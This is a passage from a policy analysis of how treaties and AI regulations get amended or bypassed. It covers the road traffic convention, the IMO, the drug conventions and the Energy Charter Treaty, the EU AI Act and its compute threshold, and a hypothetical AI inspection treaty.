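The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic sets common traffic rules so that vehicles can move easily between countries. It requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. By 2013 carmakers were asking whether modern driver-assistance systems were compatible with the control requirement, according to *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' database of vehicle rules.

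A United Nations working party on road safety approved a first correction in March 2014, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Report of the 68th session of the Working Party* (2014). The correction allowed assistance systems that met UN vehicle standards or that the driver could override or switch off. The UN circulated the text that September, and it took effect in March 2016.

The first correction was still written for vehicles with a driver. In July 2015, Belgium and Sweden proposed a further change to allow automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs' *United Nations Agreement*). Five years later, eight governments, including Belgium, Sweden, France and Russia, submitted a new Article 34bis to give "greater levels of legal certainty", according to the UN Economic and Social Council (2020). The working party adopted it in September 2020.

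The rest followed a fixed timetable, which the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021) set out for the British parliament. The UN circulated the proposal on 14 January 2021, and parties then had twelve months to accept it, reject it or ask for a conference. If fewer than a third rejected it or asked for a conference, it would take effect six months later for all the other parties. It took effect on 14 July 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention*.

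The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic*, the official record of the 1968 treaty, lists only four acceptances of the first treaty amendment on automated vehicles, from Finland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, and no rejections. The other eighty or so parties accepted it by not responding.

Under Article 34bis, a vehicle counts as having a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any applicable international rules, and national law on how the vehicle operates. The article applies only in the territory where those national rules apply (Swiss Federal Chancellery, 2022). A country can therefore allow driverless cars on its own roads without obliging its neighbours to admit them.

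Governments could ignore the permission the amendment gave them without losing anything, which helps to explain why nobody objected. Britain's Department for Transport regarded the amendment as only a clarification, since Britain thought the old text already left room for automated vehicles. A change that loosened a limit on dangerous AI models would be harder to pass, because each party would have to accept more risk from the others.

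The correction took seven years from the Belgian and Swedish proposal, of which tacit acceptance took only eighteen months. If states take four years on average to ratify, as the waiting-time model assumes, ratification by two-thirds of the parties would have taken a little over four years. Tacit acceptance therefore saved perhaps three years after adoption, but it did not shorten the five years that governments needed to agree on what to adopt.

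The United Nations lists six sets of amendments under this procedure since 1992, and all six passed. Opt-outs were most useful in the first, a long list of changes proposed by Poland. Denmark, Norway and Sweden rejected a new rule on how drivers join a motorway, and Germany rejected several other provisions. The remaining changes took effect on schedule in September 1993, even for those four countries. No party rejected the most recent set, proposed by Italy, and it took effect for everyone in February 2025 (United Nations' *Acceptance of Amendments to Articles 25 bis and 32* (2024)).

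The 1949 road traffic convention also requires a driver. Its 103 parties include the United States and Japan, neither of which has joined the 1968 convention. The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* entry for the 1949 treaty lists proposals from 2015 and 2016 to amend its rules on drivers and vehicles, but no acceptances. The Department for Transport reported that the treaty's parties were not pressing for a change. The unamended rule has not prevented driverless taxis from operating in American cities.

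### When a majority is missing

Tacit acceptance begins only after governments have adopted an amendment. The IMO's Net-Zero Framework, which would make large ships use cleaner fuel or pay for their excess emissions, stalled before adoption.

The framework is a set of amendments to MARPOL, the IMO's treaty on pollution from ships. In April 2025 the organisation's environment committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16. To be adopted at a special session in October, it needed the votes of two-thirds of the parties present and voting. The amendments would then have taken effect in March 2027 unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's shipping tonnage, objected within ten months.

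The United States threatened governments that supported the framework with port fees, visa restrictions and other penalties. It also wanted the amendments to require explicit acceptance, which would have restored the delay that tacit acceptance was meant to avoid. Before the committee could vote on adoption, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed 57 to 49.

No state had a veto over the framework, but adopting it required a two-thirds majority, while postponing it required only a simple majority. A powerful government can also use threats and favours to build a blocking minority. The adjournment delayed a decision until late 2026 at the earliest. Because the objection period and the wait after it take at least sixteen months, even amendments adopted in December 2026 could not take effect before April 2028, thirteen months later than planned.

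### How often treaties with each procedure change

These procedures are well known partly because they work, so they may give too favourable a picture. A broader survey covers 691 multilateral environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015. Just under half of them, 335, contain rules for their own amendment. Some have separate rules for annexes or particular articles, so the survey counts 491 procedures in all, sorted into four families.

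| Procedure | What it takes to change the treaty | Share of procedures | Median number of parties | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The Vienna Convention's default rules apply | – | 6 | 0.10 |
| Hard veto | No change takes effect until all parties have consented | About a third | 8 | 0.87 |
| Soft veto | All must agree to adopt a change, but each may stay outside it | 20% | 13 | 0.62 |
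| Soft majority | A qualified majority can adopt a change, and others may stay outside it | 39% | 38 | 2.75 |
| Hard majority | A qualified majority can adopt a change, and others must accept it or leave | 6% | 30 | 1.40 |

Amendments to SOLAS, the road traffic convention and the health regulations roughly follow a soft majority procedure, while adjustments to the Montreal Protocol roughly follow a hard majority procedure.

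On average, parties amended treaties with soft majority procedures about three times as often as treaties with hard veto procedures, and 27 times as often as treaties with no amendment procedure. But they amended treaties with soft vetoes less often than those with hard vetoes, even though a soft veto lets a change take effect without waiting for the slowest parliament. Something besides the veto must therefore affect how often treaties change, so replacing a hard veto with a soft majority would not necessarily triple the number of amendments.

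One reason is that the families of procedures govern different kinds of text. About 45 per cent of soft majority procedures apply to annexes, compared with 25 per cent of the others. An annex might list endangered species or banned chemicals, and governments have reason to update such a list whatever the voting rule. Also, a treaty can have a hard veto for its main text and a soft majority for its annexes, so its amendments may count towards both averages.

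The comparison between hard vetoes and soft majorities is also partly a comparison between small groups and large ones. Half of the treaties with hard vetoes have eight parties or fewer, and eight neighbouring countries can often reach unanimity. A small group can also replace an old treaty with a new one, which the survey would not count as an amendment. Large treaties have more governments that might propose a change, and they usually need a majority rule to pass one.

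Finally, negotiators who expect to revise a treaty are more likely to give it an easy amendment procedure. Those drafting a pollution treaty may plan to add chemicals every few years, while those drafting a treaty to found a research institute may expect never to amend it. The two treaties would then change at different rates even if their amendment clauses were the same.

Age probably does not explain why treaties with amendment procedures have far more amendments than treaties without them. Only about a third of new treaties had such procedures until the end of the 1960s, compared with nearly 70 per cent by the early 2000s, so treaties without them are older on average and have had more time to be amended.

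Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023) addressed some of these problems statistically in *Checking for Updates*. They followed 371 environmental treaties and measured the time from signature to the first formal change, and between later changes, counting both amendments and new protocols. By the end of 2015, parties had changed only 38 per cent of the treaties.

The analysis controlled for each treaty's subject, its number of signatories, how demanding it was and how far its members' votes at the United Nations diverged. Treaties that provided for amendments or protocols (supplementary agreements) changed at about twice the rate of those that did not. The rate was about five times as high for amendments alone, with no significant difference for protocols. This is better evidence that amendment clauses matter, though negotiators' plans could still explain part of the difference. The study mainly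 compares treaties with and without such clauses, so it does not show how much a majority rule adds.

Treaties with regular meetings of the parties also changed more often, but only after Laurens and colleagues removed extreme cases or analysed protocols and amendments separately. MARPOL, the most frequently changed treaty in the sample, does not have its own meeting of the parties. Its parties use the IMO's committee instead, so MARPOL may be an exception mainly because of how the study coded meetings.

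The strongest predictor of treaty change was a low ratification rate. In the main model, when the share of signatories that had ratified was ten percentage points lower, the rate of change was nearly 40 per cent higher. Governments may revise a treaty to win over countries that have stayed out. China and India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol because it offered developing countries no financial help. Both joined after the parties created a fund in 1990.

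Treaties whose members voted less alike at the United Nations changed almost twice as fast as average treaties with more like-minded members. This fits poorly with Tsebelis's theory, which predicts that existing rules are harder to change when veto players want different things. Laurens and colleagues think that governments with differing views may start with a modest agreement and add to it later, although the pattern also held for amendments alone. General voting records are only a rough guide to what governments want from a particular treaty, so the finding is a weak test of the theory.

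### Why states keep the veto

The survey found that governments have not used easier procedures more over time, though one might expect them to if those procedures work. Hard and soft vetoes make up 54 per cent of all procedures, and the mix has hardly changed over the decades. New treaties are more likely to contain an amendment procedure, but that procedure is no more likely to avoid a veto.

The obvious reason states refuse these procedures is that they could lose control of the treaty, as the whaling convention of 1946 shows. Ten countries concluded it, mainly to keep whale stocks large enough to hunt. By 1982 it had 37 members, many with no interest in whaling, and they set the catch limit for commercial whaling to zero, as Laurens and colleagues recount. The change needed the support of only three-fourths of those voting. A treaty that Norway had joined to manage whaling was now being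 used to end it, though Norway exercised its right to object and still hunts whales.

Powerful states have the most to lose from majority voting, since most treaties give them the same single vote as other states, but they have far more bargaining power outside the rules. In the survey, treaties without amendment procedures tended to have members with more unequal economies than treaties with them. Among the treaties with procedures, inequality was highest where there was a hard veto. Treaties that included the United States or Russia were also more likely to have hard veto procedures and less likely to have hard majority ones.

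China more often belonged to treaties with soft majority procedures. This does not necessarily mean that it cares less about control, because it had joined far fewer environmental treaties than the other countries examined, and mostly large global ones, where majority rules are common anyway. All these findings are correlations, and they do not show what any government asked for in the negotiations.

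When negotiators let a majority amend a treaty for every party, they often limit what the majority can change or which countries it can outvote. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans nuclear tests except underground, can be amended for all parties by a majority that includes the United States, Britain and Russia. Those three countries had the most testing to give up, and each kept a veto. A few other environmental treaties let a majority impose important changes on the rest, and their parties had never amended any of them.

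Governments that distrust their partners may still want ways to revise a treaty. In *A springboard or a safeguard*, Laurens (2024) studied 1,137 environmental agreements and found that provisions for adapting a treaty, which include progress reports and regular meetings as well as amendment clauses, were more common among states with weaker political and cultural ties. Laurens interprets these provisions as a safeguard for governments that are unsure how their partners will behave. A cautious government may want regular chances to reconsider a treaty and still want to keep its veto so that it cannot be outvoted.

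There is also a reasonable argument that easy amendment makes a treaty worse. Boockmann and Thurner, in *Flexibility Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Treaties*, start from the fact that complying with a treaty often requires spending that a country cannot recover. Suppose a government can spend 60 on equipping its data centres for inspection, and will gain 100 in security if all countries keep inspecting. If it can veto weaker rules and the others comply, its net gain is 40. If a majority could abolish the inspections, and there is an even chance that it will, the expected security gain is only 50, so the government would do better not to buy the equipment. An opt-out would not help, because the security comes from inspections in other countries.

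Boockmann and Thurner identify two reasons why a country may hold back from investing in compliance with a treaty. The first is hold-up: once a country has paid for its equipment, a partner that has spent little can demand concessions by threatening to stop complying. Majority voting may make this worse, because the partner can play groups of members off against one another. The second is the fear of being outvoted. A government that expected to win as often as it lost might not mind, but a cautious one would avoid large investments.

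If this is right, we should expect governments to make main texts harder to amend than annexes, where less is usually at stake. In a sample of 400 treaties and supplementary texts, Boockmann and Thurner found that a third of main texts allowed majorities to adopt amendments, compared with 41 per cent of annexes and 58 per cent of appendices to annexes. Only 3 per cent of main texts let amendments take effect unless parties objected, compared with 17 per cent of annexes and 71 per cent of their appendices. The pattern fits the model, but it would also appear if governments simply did not want to trouble their parliaments with technical details.

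MARPOL fits less well. Boockmann and Thurner use it as an example of a treaty with large unrecoverable costs, because it made shipowners fit new tankers with expensive separate ballast tanks. Yet the annexes that contain those requirements can be amended by tacit acceptance. Perhaps shipowners had little to fear, since a later amendment was far more likely to tighten the rules than to abolish them. Tightening a rule can still hurt those who dislike it, but it does not make early compliance pointless.

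## How treaties change, or lose their hold, without amendment

A treaty's meaning can change while its text stays the same, and many international lawyers think this makes treaties much less rigid than their amendment clauses suggest. The United Nations Charter, for example, requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's five permanent members for any decision that is not procedural. Under a literal reading, an abstention by one of them would block the decision. Since the 1940s the council has treated such decisions as valid despite abstentions, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. Making the same change by amendment would have required ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the council.

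Governments can also leave a treaty, ignore it, or make a new agreement with some of the other parties. These routes often free a few governments from a mistaken rule without correcting it for the rest.

### Interpretation by the parties

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty starts from the ordinary meaning of its words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Under Article 31(3), they must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and any later practice that establishes such an agreement.

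In 2018 the International Law Commission explained how a later agreement between the parties can affect a treaty's interpretation. Its conclusions are annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019). The later agreement need not be legally binding, so parliaments do not have to approve it. Silence by some parties may count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. A decision by a conference of the parties counts as such an agreement if it expresses "agreement in substance" about what the treaty means.

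The parties to the Basel Convention did this in 2011. They disagreed over how many ratifications the ban on hazardous waste exports needed, and settled the dispute with a conference decision that did not itself need ratification.

Interpretation avoids the ratification stage, where the Doha and ILO amendments spent years, but the parties still need to agree. If one party openly rejects the new reading, the others can cite their own practice, but that practice carries less weight.

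The parties must also not rewrite the text. According to the conclusions, the possibility of amending a treaty through practice "has not been generally recognized". The line between interpreting a treaty and amending it is unclear, however. For example, the Security Council can adopt a resolution when a permanent member abstains, which is hard to reconcile with the UN Charter's requirement of "concurring votes".

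Numbers leave much less room for reinterpretation. 10²⁴ cannot be read as 10²⁶, so the parties to the sixty-state inspection treaty would have to reinterpret the words around the number. If the treaty did not specify which arithmetic operations to count, they might agree to count an 8-bit operation, which is less precise and uses fewer computing resources, as one-eighth of a 64-bit operation. For a model trained entirely with 8-bit operations, the threshold would in effect rise to 8 × 10²⁴. This would correct only a small part of the hundredfold error.

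The parties might also agree to inspect the largest models first and then never inspect the rest. But under the Commission's conclusions, an agreement not to apply a treaty temporarily is not an interpretation of it. The duty to inspect models from 10²⁴ upwards would remain, and a government that wanted to embarrass a rival could invoke it.

A standard is easier to adapt. If the treaty required "appropriate" inspection of models trained with "exceptional" amounts of computing, the parties could apply it to models above 10²⁴ operations one year and above 10²⁶ a few years later. But a government could always argue that its own models were unexceptional.

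In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) argues that this drawback depends on the kind of vagueness. Lawyers dispute some flexible wording but read other flexible wording the same way, even when the technology is new and their clients' interests differ. Canfil tested the idea by commissioning 450 trained legal professionals to write opinions, randomly varying the novelty of the technology, the precision of the law and the political incentives. He concludes that trying to minimise ambiguity can make a rule harder to apply to new technology. However, the participants were trying to persuade a client and had no national AI industry to protect.

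The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two approaches. It bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, so the nerve agent used in the Salisbury attack was already illegal as a weapon, although it was not on any of the treaty's lists. Governments later added its chemical family to one of them, but only the detailed rules on declaration and inspection depended on that change.

### Interpretation by courts

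A court can change the accepted meaning of a treaty even when the parties disagree. The World Trade Organization's agreement on subsidies covers payments by "a government or any public body". *The Dynamics of International Law Redux* (Krisch, 2021) traces the dispute over what counts as a public body. From the mid-2000s, WTO panels asked whether the government controlled the organisation. This reading suited the United States, which from 2007 imposed duties on Chinese goods to offset subsidies, some of them from state-owned companies and banks.

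China challenged the duties. In 2011 the Appellate Body, then the WTO's highest tribunal, moved to a narrower test based on whether the organisation possessed or exercised governmental authority. The United States, the European Union, Canada, Mexico and Turkey had all argued against narrowing the test, and an amendment would have had no chance against their opposition. But governments that disliked the ruling accepted that it would guide later cases, and Krisch judges that by the middle of the decade the law had changed.

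The new reading was never entirely secure. The United States kept using its own approach, and after 2018 some rulings moved partly back towards it. The United States also accused the Appellate Body of exceeding its powers, in this case and others. It could not veto the reinterpretation, but it could block the appointment of new members because the WTO fills vacancies by consensus. It did so, and since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals.

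Courts are also limited, because they have to wait for someone to bring a case and can only reinterpret a term whose wording allows the new meaning. In 2009 the International Court of Justice held that *comercio* (commerce) in an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua included carrying tourists along a river. A court could not justify reading a number such as 10²⁴ as 10²⁶ in the same way.

### Twenty-five attempts to change the law

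The broadest evidence on change without amendment comes from a project that Nico Krisch and Ezgi Yildiz led at the Geneva Graduate Institute from 2018 to 2023. It covered eight fields: general international law, human rights, humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), criminal law, the law of the sea, the environment, trade and investment (Krisch 2023, *Paths of International Law*).

Krisch and Yildiz chose 25 attempts to change a rule, most of them from the past forty years, and reconstructed what helped or hindered each one. They selected the cases by reviewing established textbooks, taking four from general international law and three from each of the other fields (*From Drivers to Bystanders*), and the sample includes failed attempts. They count a rule as changed when the burden of argument for a position on the law has shifted, even if some governments still dispute the new position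 (*The Many Paths of Change in International Law*, 2023).

Krisch and Yildiz distinguish five paths:

| Path | Who brings about the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State action | Governments, by changing what they do and claim | Abstentions in the Security Council |
| Multilateral | Many governments acting within an international organisation | General Assembly resolutions on a right to water |
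| Bureaucratic | Officials or expert bodies of international organisations | The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility |
| Judicial | Courts and similar bodies | The "public body" ruling |
| Private authority | Recognised experts without a mandate from governments | The Red Cross study of unwritten humanitarian law |

In more than half of the cases, the attempt ran mainly along the bureaucratic, judicial or private paths. The two state-led paths dominated on their own in only five cases (20 per cent), and Krisch and Yildiz report that state-led attempts succeeded at about the same rate as the others. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, the project's report to its European Union funder, adds that opposition from even a substantial number of states made change harder but often could not prevent it.

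In the project's main book, *Change in international law paths, processes, power*, Krisch, Yildiz and Martínez Esponda (2026) combine the case studies with a statistical analysis. They conclude that the success of attempts to change international law depends less on broad support among states, or even on the major powers, than on support from the authorities and institutions in the field.

The right to water followed this pattern. The main UN treaty on economic and social rights does not mention it. In 2002 the expert committee that monitors the treaty, working closely with campaign groups, declared that the right existed. The United States still rejected that view in 2007. The General Assembly recognised the right in 2010 with 41 abstentions, and affirmed it without a vote in 2015. By contrast, a UN expert body's 2003 norms on the human rights duties of companies failed because Western governments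 rejected them consistently and together.

These findings weaken the claim that treaties are rigid, but less than they first appear to. Textbooks are more likely to describe attempts that had a lasting effect on the law than ones that soon failed, so the sample may overstate how well the informal paths work. Institutions may also prefer to support changes that would have succeeded anyway. And a shift in the burden of argument is a lower standard of success than a corrected rule that binds everyone. A company deciding whether to admit inspectors needs to know the threshold, which it could not learn from a better argument for 10²⁶.

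The eight fields do not include arms control, which an AI treaty with inspections might resemble most. Krisch and Yildiz argue that when states are divided or indifferent, change depends on whether some other body has enough authority to take over. Human rights law has respected courts and committees, but a new AI treaty would have no such bodies until it had created them and governments had learned to defer to them.

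Buzas and Graham argue in *Emergent Flexibility in Institutional Development* that institutions designed to be rigid can still adjust to unforeseen circumstances without formal redesign, because the people who use the rules find new ways to apply them. If they are right, a strict amendment clause is a poor guide to how much a treaty will change in practice. Krisch and Yildiz find the idea helpful but object that it does not explain why some of these attempts at change succeed and others fail.

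Change without amendment can also be slow. Krisch and colleagues accept that international law, though more dynamic than people usually assume, may still be too slow for "today's accelerated world". The right to water took eight years to get from the committee's statement to a consensus in the UN Human Rights Council. It took thirteen to reach a General Assembly resolution without a vote, two years longer than the TRIPS amendment took to gain its ratifications. Some changes are faster. In the early 1990s most lawyers thought that individuals could not be guilty under international law of war crimes committed in a civil war, and by the end of the decade most thought they could. But that change followed atrocities in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia and the creation of two international tribunals.

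### The right to leave

A government that cannot change a treaty may be able to leave it. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows a party to withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, while the 1961 drug convention requires between six and eighteen months, depending on when in the year the notice arrives.

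Under Article 56, a state can leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The departing state must then give at least twelve months' notice. When North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1997, the UN Secretary-General replied that it could do so only if every other party agreed.

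Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances, is narrower still. The change must have been unforeseen, must affect circumstances that were an essential basis of the parties' consent, and must radically transform their remaining obligations. Hungary relied on this rule to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, citing political upheaval and new environmental knowledge, among other things. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997, partly because advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen.

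Withdrawal ends one state's future obligations but leaves the treaty unchanged for the others. If a country left the inspection treaty because its threshold of 10²⁴ was too low, the other 59 would still have to inspect thousands of harmless models. The departing country would also no longer have to inspect the dangerous ones, including those above 10²⁶, even if it agreed that those need inspecting.

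### Bolivia's exit and return

Bolivia escaped one rule of the 1961 drug convention while keeping the rest. The rule required parties to abolish the chewing of coca leaf within 25 years of the convention's entry into force. Chewing the leaf is an old custom in the Andes, and Bolivia's 2009 constitution protects coca as part of the country's heritage. That year Bolivia proposed deleting the ban. The amendment would have taken effect if no party had rejected it within eighteen months, but the United States and more than a dozen other governments did.

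In June 2011 Bolivia gave notice that it would leave the convention, and its withdrawal took effect on 1 January 2012. It then applied to rejoin with a reservation, a statement that excludes or limits a treaty's effect on one party. The reservation allowed traditional uses of coca on Bolivian territory and the farming and trade needed to supply them. Under the convention, a reservation of this kind stands unless a third of the parties object within twelve months. Blocking Bolivia's would have taken about sixty objections, and only fifteen governments objected. Bolivia became a party again in February 2013.

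A small group of governments could block the amendment, but a group of about the same size could not block the reservation because the convention required more objections for that. The manoeuvre took almost four years from the first proposal, and Bolivia spent thirteen months of that time outside the convention. It also risked being kept out if enough governments objected.

The International Narcotics Control Board complained that leaving the convention and rejoining with a reservation was contrary to the convention's spirit. Bolivia's reservation also changed nothing for other countries, since coca leaf is still in Schedule I and the ban on chewing it is still in the text. Other governments could tolerate the exception because coca chewing in Bolivia does them little harm. They would be less tolerant of a country that rejoined an AI treaty with a reservation exempting its own models, and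 many treaties forbid reservations altogether.

### The Energy Charter Treaty

Withdrawing from the Energy Charter Treaty left states bound by its disputed rules for decades, although it may have helped the remaining parties change them. The treaty dates from 1994 and was meant to encourage investment in the energy industries of the former Soviet bloc. It lets foreign investors take governments to arbitration, and by the late 2010s many European politicians thought it protected fossil fuel companies against climate policy.

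Negotiations to modernise the treaty began in 2020, and the parties agreed in principle in June 2022. The new text would have let the EU and Britain end protection for most new fossil fuel investments from August 2023, and for existing ones after ten years or at the end of 2040, whichever came first. Adopting it required unanimity among the parties voting. France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Poland decided that the new text did not go far enough and announced they would leave. The EU could not agree on a position, and the vote planned for November 2022 did not take place.

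A party's withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty takes effect a year after it gives notice, but investments made before then keep their protection for another twenty years. France left in December 2023, so it can face claims over older investments until December 2043. If the modernised text had taken effect for France, protection for existing fossil fuel investments would have ended at least three years earlier. But the treaty does not protect investments made in France after it left.

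Italy had already faced a claim during the twenty years after its withdrawal. It left at the start of 2016, and the following year the British oil company Rockhopper challenged Italy's refusal to let it drill offshore. Arbitrators awarded the company about €190 million in 2022. A review panel annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, not because Italy had left.

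EU governments have tried to shorten the twenty-year period by reinterpreting the treaty. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that investors from one member state could not use the treaty's arbitration clause against another. In June 2024 the EU and 26 of its members declared that the clause had never applied between them. Most arbitration tribunals have refused to accept this, partly because some of the parties cannot decide among themselves what the treaty means for all of them.

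The departures made it easier for the remaining parties to change the text. In May 2024 EU governments agreed that the Union itself would leave, and that members wishing to remain could allow the modernised text to be adopted. The parties adopted it that December, two years late. It still needed ratification by three-fourths of them, although it began to apply provisionally in September 2025. A state that leaves gives up its veto, so withdrawal can help to correct a rule if the departing states were blocking the change, but makes correction less likely if they were pressing for it.

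### Ignoring the rule, or agreeing separately

Governments often stay in a treaty but stop applying the part they dislike. Canada's foreign minister acknowledged in 2018 that legalising cannabis would contravene the drug conventions, but Canada did not leave them or ask for a reservation. The United States, where many states now license cannabis shops, has argued instead that the conventions give governments discretion in how they enforce their laws.

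If all the parties ignored a rule and none of them complained, their practice might eventually count as an agreement about what the treaty requires. The ban on cannabis is far from that point, because the Narcotics Control Board and many governments still object to legalization. In practice Canada can keep cannabis legal, but the ban still constrains countries that take their treaty obligations more seriously.

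Non-compliance could work fairly well for the inspection treaty at first, because the mistaken threshold would do little damage if every government quietly skipped models below 10²⁶. But no government could easily tell whether the others were skipping only harmless models. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, when a serious breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend the treaty for itself. Breaching a limit on dangerous AI would probably have that effect. Governments that routinely ignored the threshold would then give each other an excuse to drop the treaty's good rules too.

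A group of parties can also make a separate agreement. After the WTO's Appellate Body stopped working, the EU, China and several other members set up a substitute in 2020 that uses arbitration to hear appeals in disputes among themselves. It restored most of what they had lost in their dealings with each other, but it cannot hear an appeal in a dispute with the United States, which has not joined. A separate agreement to raise the inspection threshold would work less well because, like a partial amendment, it could not reduce what its members owed to the parties outside it.

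The next table applies each route to the error in the inspection treaty.

| Route | Whose agreement it needs | Effect on a threshold that should be 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed interpretation | All parties, though silence may count | Small adjustments through the definition of an operation |
| Court ruling | The judges | Almost none, though a vague standard could change for everyone |
| Withdrawal | The departing state alone | Removes the whole treaty for that state and leaves 10²⁴ for the rest |
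| Return with a reservation | The returning state, unless enough parties object | Could give that state 10²⁶, if the treaty allows reservations |
| Non-compliance | Nobody | Relief for as long as nobody complains |
| Separate agreement | The parties that join it | None on what they owe to the others |

Only agreed interpretation and court rulings can correct a rule for all the parties, and they work best on vague wording. A wrong number in the main text of a treaty still needs an amendment, unless it is a misprint, which the depositary can correct if no state objects.

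## How quickly national AI law is revised

Governments have often changed AI rules since 2024, sometimes in a single day. But legislatures have also left obsolete technology laws in place for decades, so an easy procedure for changing a rule does not guarantee that anyone will use it.

The European Union is based on treaties, which all its member states must ratify, but its regulations work much like national statutes. They bind people and companies in every member state directly, without ratification.

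### The record since 2024

| Change | Proposed | Completed | Time taken | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | In force August 2024 | 39 months | Created the EU's AI rules |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | 19 November 2025 | In force 27 July 2026 | 8 months | Postponed duties for high-risk systems, eased some rules and added a ban |
| Colorado postponement | August 2025 | Signed 28 August 2025 | About a week | Moved the Act's start from February to June 2026 |
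| Colorado replacement | Spring 2026 | Due in force January 2027 | About 8 months | Replaced the Act with a narrower law |
| Revocation of the US executive order | No proposal stage | 20 January 2025 | Same day | Ended the federal AI policy of 2023 |
| Withdrawal of the US chip export rule | No proposal stage | 13 May 2025 | Same day | Dropped worldwide limits on exports of AI chips |

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following technical standards, which the European Commission requested in May 2023. The standards bodies missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Many member states were also late setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act.

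The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus that November. Parliament and the member governments reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Fazlioglu of the privacy association IAPP. The amendment came into force six days before the high-risk duties were due to apply. It delayed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. If the problem was recognized when the first deadline was missed, correcting it took about fifteen months.

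Colorado took longer, although its legislature had passed its AI Act in about five weeks in spring 2024. The Act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations in May 2024 and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. A bill to amend it failed a year later. In August 2025 a special session changed only the starting date, and in May 2026 the legislature replaced the Act with a law that relies more on notices to the people affected and human review of decisions. More than two and a half years will have passed between the governor's first objections and the start of the new law.

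Neither of the two federal changes required an act of Congress. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. The Commerce Department issued the chip export rule in the last week of Biden's term. The rule would have divided countries into three groups with different access to advanced chips. Two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would formally repeal it later.

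This record probably makes revision look easier than it usually is. Apart from the executive order, all these rules changed before their main duties applied, so few companies had built their business around them and no inspectors' jobs depended on them. The table also leaves out rules that stayed the same even though someone wanted to change them.

### The EU's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

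The legislators expected this number to become outdated. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a procedure with these steps:

1. The Commission consults experts from every member state.
2. It adopts the new threshold and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments vote.
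3. Either institution has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the new threshold enters into force. It can do so sooner if both say that they will not object.

These steps, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 97*, resemble tacit acceptance, because silence counts as consent. But the power to block a change is much less widely shared than in most treaties. An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments, so no single country can stop a change. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes.

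By July 2025 many people already saw the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models as outdated. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising it (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). The Commission planned to brief governments that September. In February 2026 its priorities for the year included a review of the threshold (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Two months later the Commission had still not committed to an update, although dozens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

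The consolidated AI Act of 27 July 2026 still sets the training compute threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission can change this number through a procedure that takes three to six months once it decides to act, but it did not do so in the year after governments began pressing for a new one. Over much the same period, the EU drafted the Omnibus and passed it through the full legislative process.

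One possible reason is that people disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall. Suppose better algorithms now let a developer achieve with 10²⁴ operations what took 10²⁵ in 2023. If the threshold is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, it should fall to 10²⁴. If it is meant to cover only the few most advanced models, it should rise as the leading companies use more computing. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise it. But if the Commission did so, models more capable than any that existed when the legislators chose the number would fall below it.

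The error may also be less harmful than it seems. A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. But both routes take staff time, and the numerical threshold was meant to make judging models one by one unnecessary.

### EU regulations and EU treaties

The governments that amended the AI Act in eight months must follow a stricter procedure to amend the EU's founding treaties. Amending a regulation requires a Commission proposal, a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, which is normally fifteen of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A treaty amendment normally needs the agreement of every government, and every member state must then ratify it.

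The next table compares how long each text took to enter into force after its signature or final adoption.

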